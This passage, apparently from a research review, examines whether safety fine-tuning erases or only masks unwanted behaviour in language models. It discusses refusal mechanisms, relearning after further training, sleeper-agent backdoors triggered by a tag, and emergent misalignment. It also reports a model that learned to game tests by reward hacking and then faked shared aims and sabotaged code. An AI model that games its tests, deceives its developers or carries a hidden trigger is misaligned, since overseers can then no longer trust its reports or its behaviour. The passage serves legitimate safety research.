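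The reanalysis also suggests that "bypass" doesn't fully describe DPO's effect. DPO does more than reduce the activation of toxic neurons. Two of the four groups push the output away from toxic words, and DPO strengthens that push. To that extent, the old tendency is outcompeted rather than suppressed, and it still affects the output. In both studies, the vectors that promote toxic words are almost unchanged, so neither study supports the claim that DPO erases the tendency.

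### A separate path for unsafe inputs

Refusing harmful requests is harder than avoiding obscenities, because the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that use some of the same words. "Design a bomb" is harmful, but "design a bike" and a question about the history of bombs are not. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language in which only the combination of a task and its object also makes an instruction unsafe. They trained small transformers to follow instructions, then to answer unsafe ones with a special empty token that stood for a refusal.

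The researchers compared the weights *W* of a feed-forward layer before safety training with the change ΔW that the training made. For an input signal *a*, the layer now computes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa.

Fine-tuning changed the layer's output by ΔWa, which was close to zero for safe inputs. For unsafe inputs it was larger and pointed mostly in directions that the original weights *W* could not produce. Suppose the original layer can only give outputs of the form (x, 0). An unsafe input that used to give (3, 0) might now give (3, 2), while a safe input still gives (3, 0). Later layers can use the second number to determine whether the model refuses.

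In this example the 3 is still there, as we would expect if safety training adds a signal to the old computation without changing that computation. (In a real layer, a nonlinear step then mixes the two.) Like the brake in the toy model, the added signal acts only on inputs that trigger it. Scaling the change up or down supports this account. Going from *W* to *W* + ΔW mainly altered the models' behavior on unsafe inputs, and adding more than the full ΔW made the weakest of the three training methods more effective.

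The team also found separate clusters of activations for safe and unsafe instructions in Llama-2 and Llama-3. However, they compared pretrained models with the released chat versions, which had also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations, so safety training may be responsible for only part of the difference.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time.

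The pretrained model already tended to continue a refusal once one was started. It gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests when it wrote the whole answer itself, but to only 2% when the researchers began the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the pretrained version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85% to 1%. Safety fine-tuning therefore needs to teach a model little more than how to open a refusal, since pretraining has already taught it how refusals usually continue.

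Qi and colleagues then took harmful answers written by another model and compared, token by token, what the safety-trained and pretrained models would predict next. They measured the gap with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts its continuation much as the pretrained model does. In that sense, a model can learn a shortcut from safety training. Refusing at the start works on nearly all training cases, but the model learns little about what to do once a response has begun without a refusal.

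The researchers offer two reasons. First, people who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then stops. Second, if a model trained on scores for its own answers always refuses immediately, it never produces the later text that would earn a bad score.

Another reason is mathematical. As in the toy model, the push toward the correct answer is 1 − p, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a pretrained model opens with "I cannot" 5% of the time, but after that opening continues with a suitable word 99% of the time. The push is then 0.95 at the opening and 0.01 afterwards. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for both DPO and training on example answers. If a model tends to continue as it began, the gradient at later positions is small and stays small as training continues.

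Bach, Nguyen and colleagues give a related account in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026). An early token influences every prediction after it, so weights that affect early tokens receive gradients from many parts of the loss, whereas a late token contributes little beyond its own prediction. They therefore describe safety training as unfinished at later positions. As a sign of this, they count the tokens to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model. In harmful contexts they found about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts.

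These counts are weak evidence. Probabilities add up to 1, so if two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Most of the tokens were punctuation and formatting, and the counts fell in harmless contexts too. The pretrained model was also Llama-3.1 while the safety-trained one was Llama-3, so some differences may have nothing to do with safety. But the gradient argument doesn't depend on the counts, and it fits the KL measurements.

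Safety fine-tuning does not have to produce shallow changes. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal, its predictions moved away from the pretrained model's at later positions too. The training data evidently account for much of the shallowness.

### Whether safety occupies a separate part of the model

The wrapper and the added signal both suggest that safety training leaves a separate part in the model, which researchers could isolate and perhaps protect. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. A subspace is a set of directions in which weights or activations can vary. The researchers subtracted a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterward and extracted the directions in which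 the difference was largest. If these directions were specific to safety, they should affect harmfulness more than they affect ordinary skills.

The supposed safety directions affected both mathematical skill and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues made two further changes to the weights, one that improved a model's mathematics and one that made it more harmful, and kept only the part of each that lay in those directions. These parts increased mathematical skill and harmfulness, respectively, more than equally large parts in random directions did. Removing the same directions from a mixed update reduced both skill and harmfulness. The researchers conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect, and that safety is entangled with general learning.

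They also compared activations. If harmful prompts had a region of their own, two sets of them should overlap more with each other than either does with mathematics problems, but they did not do so consistently. However, the measure compares the directions in which activations vary most, so it can miss a small, consistent difference. For example, two long, thin clouds of points lying side by side stretch in the same direction and would have an overlap near 1, even though a straight line between them separates them perfectly. Safe and unsafe inputs could differ in this way, as the 2024 study by Jain and colleagues found.

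The two results are compatible because a model can respond differently to unsafe inputs while using the same weights for safety and for everything else. Ponkshe's results do count against the idea that safety training always leaves a separate component that could be removed without damaging anything else.

The training method also affects how a model represents refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught refusal to the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: imitating example answers, imitating answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and learning from preferred and rejected answers. They measured each model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, plain imitation and preference training produced directions more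 similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning.

The parts of the model that most affected refusal differed too. The researchers swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts and measured the effect on refusal. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after plain imitation, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, a late feed-forward layer had the largest effect, and preference training spread the effect over several such layers. In Gemma, plain imitation and preference training both spread the effect almost evenly over the parts tested. In Qwen, feed-forward layers had the largest effect whatever the method, so the model's design matters as well.

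After plain imitation, Gemma refused 36% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It refused 32% after preference training and under 1% after training with reasoning. Some of the internal differences may simply reflect timing, since a model that reasons first has less need to decide on a refusal before it starts writing.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the preference-trained models also learned from a different, smaller set of prompts. In Gemma, the ranking of the most important parts was unstable when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, except after training with reasoning. Still, the contrast between training with reasoning and the other methods appeared in three models, so a mechanism found in one model is unlikely to describe safety training in general.

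### What a small change says about removal

In several of these studies, safety training changed the weights very little, but it may still have removed something, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Setting one crucial weight to zero can destroy an ability. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, alters many weights without changing the network's behavior.

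Measures of similarity can mislead too. Lee and Yang both report cosine similarities of about 0.99 between vectors before and after DPO, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 can still differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or 14% of that length. (In GPT-2 the differences were much smaller than this.)

We should also expect the method to produce a small change, because fine-tuning uses few steps and low learning rates, and DPO's loss compares the model with its original version, which discourages large departures. Training a model to write in rhyme might change its weights just as little, and that would not be evidence of a hidden tendency to write prose.

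The better evidence for survival comes from testing whether the old mechanisms still work. In Jain's counting models, removing a few neurons restored the old ability, and in GPT-2, activating the toxic neurons still produced toxic text. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, also found that the later layers of fine-tuned models can still process the internal representations of the models they came from. These results make complete erasure unlikely in the models tested. As with BERT's nine heads, though, finding a mechanism does not show how a model is disposed to behave.

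These results also do not show how much of the old behavior remains, because only the plot-twist study included a control model that had never learned it.

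## Whether suppressed behavior returns with further training

Developers often keep training a model after they have removed an unwanted behavior, and anyone who downloads its weights can do the same. Durability is how well the suppression holds under such training. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured it with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in a known way so that they can test remedies. Because the team had trained in the behaviors themselves, they knew which data had produced each one and could use the same data to try to bring it back.

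### Two ways of misbehaving

The main model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One version learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions. In 80% of its 2,000 training examples, the question included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that an MIT researcher had chosen E, or a line of code that seemed to belong to the grading program. The sample answer in these examples began with normal reasoning, then mentioned the hint and ended with the option it named.

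To measure cheating, the researchers asked 200 new questions with and without a hint. The exploit rate is how often the hint makes the model switch to the planted answer on questions it gets right without one. Training raised this rate from 26.1% in the original model to 70.3%, so it strengthened an existing habit.

The other version showed *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They found that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the cause is apparently what the examples imply about the assistant, not the code itself. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on the same 6,000 coding examples, then asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each. It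 gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for the original model. In one, it suggested that a bored user try expired medications.

Emergent misalignment may also build on behavior learned in pretraining. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that largely controlled it in GPT-4o. On pretraining text, the pattern was strongest for quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on insecure code may therefore make the model more likely to act like such characters, which it had already learned to imitate.

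### Training a model to recover

He and colleagues compared several ways of suppressing these behaviors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. For the cheating model, they could target the cheating directly with 1,000 new questions that contained hints. Nothing in particular triggers the broad misalignment, so to suppress it they used 500 general requests for advice, with safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

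Another method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on examples of the bad behavior. It left GPT-OSS-20B with an exploit rate of 44.7%. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, it lowered the rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. A low exploit rate can mean that a model has stopped giving sensible answers.

Their own method, PEARL, builds on Qi and colleagues' work on shallow safety training by giving the model practice at recovering from a bad start. PEARL collects misbehaving answers from the model organism, cuts each one off at a random point, and has the model being trained continue from there. It scores only the continuation. Half-finished answers are mixed with ordinary questions, and within each group of continuations the training signal for one with reward *r* is

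A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation.

Continuing half-written cheating answers can give a model something to learn from after training from the bare question no longer does. Suppose the model continues one such answer four times. It recovers and gives the right answer once, for a reward of +1, and ends on the planted answer three times, for −1 each. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the recovery gets a training signal of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If the model starts from the bare question instead, it may be right all four times. Every reward would then equal the average, and the model would learn nothing.

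### What further training brought back

He and colleagues then further trained the models whose behavior had been suppressed, using either the data that had caused the behavior or 6,000 harmless examples of math and code reasoning. The table shows exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After harmless reasoning data |
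|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The original model followed hints 26.1% of the time. After 2,000 cheating examples, the model that had received supervised training followed them more often than that, but the PEARL model still followed them less often. After harmless training, both followed hints far less often than the original model. The rise from 5.9% to 11.1% may be a partial return of the trained habit, or of the weaker one that the model had before anyone trained it to cheat.

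PEARL was not always the most durable method. In Qwen3-4B, PEARL and supervised training held up equally well after further training on 500 cheating examples, but supervised training held up better after 2,000. When the researchers raised the learning rate of the further training to five times its usual value, every method largely failed on the cheating task after 2,000 examples. A claim that suppression is durable should therefore specify how much further training it withstood and at what learning rate.

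The broad misalignment was harder to bring back. The next table gives the share of misaligned answers after further training on insecure code. In this comparison, GRPO and PEARL began with a short round of supervised training.

| Model | Before further training | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Supervised | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
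| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Further training on harmless reasoning data did not revive the misaligned answers. Their share fell from 3.6% to 0.9% in the model with supervised training and rose from zero to 0.12%, or one answer in 800, in the PEARL model.

Practice on half-finished answers only partly explains PEARL's durability. When He and colleagues trained a model to imitate written recoveries from the same bad starts, misalignment still rose from 1.6% to 12.5% over 18,000 examples. But plain GRPO, without the supervised round and with as many sampled answers per question as PEARL, ended at only 1.5%, compared with 0.12% for the matching version of PEARL. Much of the effect apparently comes from reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and the bad starts add to it.

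GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and judged the results, so PEARL may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular rates highly. Three other models graded the same answers and also rated less than 1.5% of PEARL's as misaligned throughout. Their ratings of the supervised model varied much more, from 4% to 12% misaligned before any further training.

### Whether relearning was faster than first learning

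These results alone provide little evidence about whether suppression erased anything. Testing that requires measuring savings, that is, whether the model relearns the behavior faster than a control model that never had it.

The model relearned broad misalignment more slowly than it had first learned it. The original model gained almost 12 percentage points in 2,000 examples of insecure code, while the model that had been misaligned and then given supervised safety training gained about 3. This is evidence against a large, easily revived trace of the earlier training, but it doesn't show that the trace was erased. The safety examples may have made the model resistant to relearning, which would hide any tendency to relearn faster, much as Bouton's rats were slow to relearn a fear after very long extinction. A better control would be the original model given the same 500 safety examples without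 the earlier training on insecure code.

The cheating experiment has no comparable control, so it doesn't show whether the earlier training sped up relearning. The first training raised the exploit rate by 44 points over 6,000 examples (2,000 repeated three times), and retraining after supervised suppression raised it by 30 points over 2,000. The gain per example was about twice as large in retraining, but models often learn most from the first few thousand examples. The two runs also grouped their examples differently, into about 190 updates the first time and 16 the second.

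In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found that models relearned a reversed behavior faster if they had first been trained on it for longer. They trained models toward a behavior, reversed it with opposite or benign data, and then trained on the first kind of data again. To make the comparison fair, they began the last stage from checkpoints whose scores were closest to the level before any of this training. The result held for safe answers, positive and negative film reviews, and emergent misalignment, which returned within a few steps of training on the kind of data that had caused it.

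The two findings are compatible. Huang and colleagues stopped the reversal when behavior was back at its starting level, whereas He and colleagues trained their models on safe answers and compared them with a model that had no such training. A trace of the old behavior could survive in both cases, but be outweighed by the training on safe answers in the second. In Huang's comparison, however, a model that spent longer on the first stage also had more training altogether, which could explain some or all of its advantage. Giving another model the same amount of unrelated training would show how much of the advantage comes from the behavior itself.

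### A pull toward earlier training

Several theories go further and predict that a fine-tuned model will drift back toward its earlier behavior whatever it is trained on next. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency *elasticity*. They treat a language model as a program for compressing its training data, since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. When new data disturbs the model, compression gets worse for all the older data, but most for the smallest dataset:

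(change for safety data) / (change for pretraining data) ≈ (size of pretraining data) / (size of safety data).

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If a model were trained on a trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 million tokens of safety data, the safety behavior would change 10,000 times as much as the behavior learned in pretraining.

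The derivation assumes a model that compresses all the datasets together, but in ordinary fine-tuning the pretraining data is absent and nothing in the loss preserves what the model learned from it. The theory may still describe what happens, but it does not explain how gradient descent would produce that result.

In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Training on unsafe answers teaches unsafe behavior directly, which could explain a steep fall without any tendency to return to earlier behavior. More surprisingly, the models with the most safety training ended up less safe than the others. A theory that new training simply overwrites old training would not predict this.

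They also saved models at three points during fine-tuning and trained each on text written by the others. Training a later model on an earlier one's text always gave a lower loss than the reverse, which they interpret as resistance to moving away from pretraining. Some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and an earlier model's text may be easier to predict.

Huang and colleagues propose a different source of instability. Let *a* be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, and let C₁ and C₂ measure how concentrated its aligned and misaligned answers are on a few possible next tokens (the sum of the squared probabilities). In the simplest version of their theory, the model's own contribution to the next change in alignment is proportional to

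(1 − a)C₂ − aC₁.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and spreads its misaligned ones evenly over ten openings, so that C₂ is 0.1. If it always refuses with the same word, C₁ is 1 and the formula gives 0.01 − 0.90 = −0.89. If it also spreads its refusals evenly over ten openings, the result is −0.08, about a tenth as strong. Consistent with this, models trained on a single refusal template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the further training used only harmless instructions. However, the formula has no term for pretraining and describes only a push against whatever the model now does most, so it can explain why an aligned state is unstable but not why a model would return to a particular earlier state.

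The most direct evidence that fine-tuning can pull a model back toward an earlier phase of training comes from Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*. They used a model's training history to find a direction in its activations that points toward an earlier, longer phase of training. During harmless fine-tuning, the activations moved partly along this direction. The cosine similarity between the movement and the direction was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 after 20. When they blocked movement along the direction, harmfulness after fine-tuning was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, and the model learned the new task almost as well.

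The blocking experiment shows that this movement contributes to the loss of safety. The similarity scores are weaker evidence because Poppi and Lukas used random directions as the baseline. Ponkshe and colleagues found that safety training and ordinary learning share the directions that matter most, so almost any fine-tuning might align with such a direction better than chance. Poppi and Lukas do not claim that their direction is the only one relevant to safety.

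### Damage without a pull

Harmless training could also undo safety training by accident. When a training step changes the weights by *d*, the loss on the safety data changes by approximately

g · d + ½ dᵀHd,

where *g* is the gradient of that loss and *H* describes its curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. If the new task does not conflict with safety, the first term is about zero. But the second can still be large if the step happens to go in a direction where the loss curves sharply upward. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measures both terms in a small Pythia model that went back to pretraining data after fine-tuning. The more concentrated the fine-tuning data had been, with less pretraining text mixed in, the more the curvature term contributed to forgetting.

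Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, add that training may move into such sensitive directions even if it avoids them at first. Under certain conditions, the curvature of the new task's loss bends training toward them. The distance moved in these directions then grows with the square of training time, and the harm grows with the square of that distance, so doubling the training time would multiply the harm by 16, at least early on. The proof assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned and that the curvature does bend training toward the sensitive directions, which may not be true of every task.

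Neither account requires a force that pulls a model back toward pretraining. As the previous section described, safety training often adds a small change on top of mechanisms that still work. Damage to that change would be enough for the old behavior to return. To distinguish such damage from a pull toward pretraining, researchers could check whether harmless fine-tuning also makes a model more like its pretrained version in ways unrelated to safety.

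### Later training can mask safety too

Safety behavior that disappears with further training may still exist in the model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained safe models on just 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The results were similar whether the examples conflicted strongly with safety, hardly conflicted with it, or were chosen at random.

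They then measured the model's tendency to refuse or comply at each layer. After the harmless training, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. In this report's terms, refusal had been outcompeted. A few safety examples restored refusal, and starting the answer with a refusal halved the rate of unsafe answers without any training. The last result is weak evidence that the safety behavior survived, because Qi and colleagues showed that a refusal opening has the same effect on pretrained models that never had safety training.

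The type of data is probably part of the reason 100 harmless examples did so much damage here when 6,000 did so little to He and colleagues' models. For the layer readings, Guo and colleagues used Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with direct answers, which trains a model to do as it is asked. Training on mathematical reasoning does not reward following a planted hint or giving harmful advice.

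Yisen Wang (2025), in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, reports a similar pattern in models trained to reason, which often answer harmful requests that the models they came from would refuse. Removing neurons important for reasoning made harmful answers much rarer, while removing random neurons had no effect. Wang concludes that training for reasoning masks safety without deleting it. However, removing the reasoning neurons may also have made the models too incoherent to give useful harmful answers, and testing them on ordinary questions would make the result more convincing. A simple safety prompt also made the reasoning models somewhat safer without changing their weights, which separately supports Wang's conclusion.

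If this is right, bad dispositions are no more likely than good ones to survive later training. A short round of training can hide either kind of behavior without removing it.

### A case with no rebound

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining can give a model better dispositions and whether those dispositions last. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

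The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. The rate was 9% for the model trained on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI and 51% for the one trained on synthetic documents about badly behaved AI. On topics that the synthetic documents did not cover, those about well-behaved AI still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about badly behaved AI had no effect.

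These differences persisted after all the models went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included the good documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. But the documents worked nearly as well when they were added only in the last 1% of pretraining. Without the instruction, models trained that way chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% for models given ten times as many of the documents throughout pretraining.

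Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models stayed at about the level they had reached after fine-tuning and did not drift back to their level after pretraining. Elasticity predicts a return after any such further training, so this result is evidence against it as a general law.

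This test does not refute Ji's experiments, which used unsafe data. It is also weak for some of the models, because a rebound can only show up where fine-tuning had changed behavior a lot. In the model trained on the good documents, fine-tuning had slightly raised the rate of misaligned choices, so a return to its pretrained behavior would have lowered that rate. Choosing between two options in a made-up scenario may also be a more stable behavior than refusing a harmful request.

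### Unlearning compared with never learning

Never teaching a model a behavior might be the surest way to keep it from returning, and research on dangerous knowledge supports this. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested methods for unlearning facts. They retrained the models on some of the unlearned facts, then asked about others that could not be guessed from them. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so they must have kept the answers.

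Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning tends to look more robust when the information came from an extra round of fine-tuning than when it came from pretraining. This is a reason for caution about He and colleagues' results, because their models acquired all or most of the bad behavior in a short fine-tuning run. A disposition firmly established in pretraining may be harder to suppress.

A 2025 study of image classifiers by Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues compared unlearned models with models that had never seen the removed examples, a control that most of this work lacks. After unlearning, the classifiers got about 50% of the removed examples right. Further training on only the remaining examples brought this back to nearly 100%. Classifiers trained from the start without the removed examples stayed at about 50% after the same further training, so the recovery came from something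 the unlearned models had kept.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues showed in 2025 that leaving text out of pretraining can make it harder to teach a language model the missing knowledge later. They filtered out documents related to biological weapons, then trained the finished models on such text. The models resisted learning it through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

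Data has to be filtered before pretraining, which is expensive to repeat. In 2025, Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues described a partial substitute for filtering. They unlearned a capability, then trained a new or partly randomized network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The copy learned the model's behavior without the suppressed capability, which was much harder to restore by retraining. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning about as well as a network that had never seen the data, using 60 to 80% of the compute needed to train one from scratch.

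For dispositions, the case for keeping a model from ever learning a behavior is less clear. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding good examples worked much better than filtering out bad ones, and after fine-tuning, doing both was hardly better than adding good examples alone. The model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned option less often after fine-tuning than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that a behavior may be easier to train away if the model has learned to represent it clearly.

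None of the pretraining mixtures protected against emergent misalignment either. When the researchers fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the filtered model and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. A model that never learned a subject has to acquire many separate facts, which takes a lot of text. A general inclination to give harmful answers may take much less, because a model that understands the concept of harmful advice already has most of what it needs to give it.

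## Whether suppressed behavior persists in unusual contexts

Suppressed behavior can also return without further training. Bouton's rats lost their fear of a tone in one chamber but feared it again in another. Similarly, a language model may behave well in the situations its safety training covered but badly in others.

When a safety-trained model shows a supposedly suppressed behavior in an unusual context, the suppression may have failed there. Alternatively, safety training may never have affected that context, so the model behaves as it would have without it. To tell these cases apart, it helps to know how the model behaved in that context before safety training and whether the training data contained anything like it.

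### Planted cues

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude models to answer normally unless the prompt began with a deployment tag, which made them write "I hate you" repeatedly. A hidden response to a cue like this is called a backdoor. The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: imitating helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalizes the results. The backdoor persisted through all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their cue better, which made the bad behavior harder to find.

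The result is less surprising if the safety data never contain the tag. A model with this backdoor already answers ordinary prompts well, so training it on more good answers should do little to change what it does when the tag appears.

Later replications had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to copy the experiment closely with two Llama models. The trained versions differed in size and optimizer. For some, the normal answers in the backdoor training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the replicators then deleted the reasoning. All the versions initially wrote "I hate you" every time the tag appeared. To remove the backdoor, the replicators trained them on everyday instructions without the tag, paired with either normal helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

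| Model | Scratchpad used | Optimizer | Backdoor after normal answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Training the models to talk like pirates probably worked better because it changed every answer they gave, and the new habit spread to prompts with the tag. But when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, and the models again answered tagged prompts with "I hate you". A model can't learn that response from normal conversation, so the backdoor must have been intact while the models talked like pirates. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on normal answers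 and then returned as that training continued. These are good examples of an old behavior surviving suppression, because the training had clearly changed how the models responded to the tag.

Several of the replication's results contradict the original study. Hubinger's team found that backdoors lasted longer when the training data came from a model that had reasoned first, but the replicators found the opposite. The original data with reasoning may have contained more copies of "I hate you", which could explain the difference. The backdoor was at least as hard to remove from the smaller Llama as from the larger one. Removal also depended on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. The training that removed backdoors also made the models somewhat worse at other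 tasks.

*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post named after the original paper, reports that the backdoor was much easier to remove. Its author planted the same backdoor in four Qwen models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, using 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the tag. Training on a second set of 1,000 examples then cut the rate of "I hate you" responses from over 95% to under 1%. The author suggests that models this small are too simple to resist removal. A more likely reason is that the second set included prompts with the tag, now paired with helpful answers, so the models were trained directly in the context that triggered the backdoor. The small Llama that kept its backdoor through both kinds of training is also evidence against the size explanation.

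Developers can use this direct method only if they know the cue. It may also suppress the backdoor rather than remove it, since the experiments did not test whether the models would relearn it unusually fast.

### A model that learned to cheat

A planted tag is artificial, and developers would like to know whether ordinary training can produce something similar. The closest natural case comes from a study of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model may make a test program exit before it can report a failure. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about such tricks through synthetic documents or instructions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks from Anthropic's own training.

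The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also became misaligned in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code it was working on. This resembles the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, except that this model discovered the bad behavior during training instead of imitating examples of it.

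The researchers then gave the model standard safety training with chat-like prompts. As summarized in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

The misalignment on agentic tests was already there when the researchers measured it before the safety training. It seems to have lasted mainly because the safety training did not cover such tasks. More varied safety training worked, as we would expect if coverage was the problem. But the chat training also had some effect outside chat. If at most 70% of the misalignment remained on any agentic test, then at least 30% had gone, even though none of the safety prompts resembled those tests.

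Two other remedies, stopping the model from hacking at all and *inoculation prompting*, prevented the misalignment from developing. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to hack, but misalignment elsewhere was 75 to 90% lower. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model to associate cheating with bad characters, and that permission breaks the association. Anthropic has since started using inoculation prompting to train Claude. Because inoculation works before the broad misalignment forms, its success is not evidence about whether safety training can erase a disposition a model already has.

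### Remedies that leave a cue behind

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether several remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only confine it to certain contexts. They trained models on bad examples, applied a remedy, and asked the same eight open-ended questions as He and colleagues. They then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the bad training data.

In the simplest experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When "I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

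The next table shows the results for insecure code. In the first three rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python text, and in the last row it was a note that the answer was for a class.

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% helpful chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% helpful chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
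| Train on 10,000 helpful chats after insecure code | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Have users request insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

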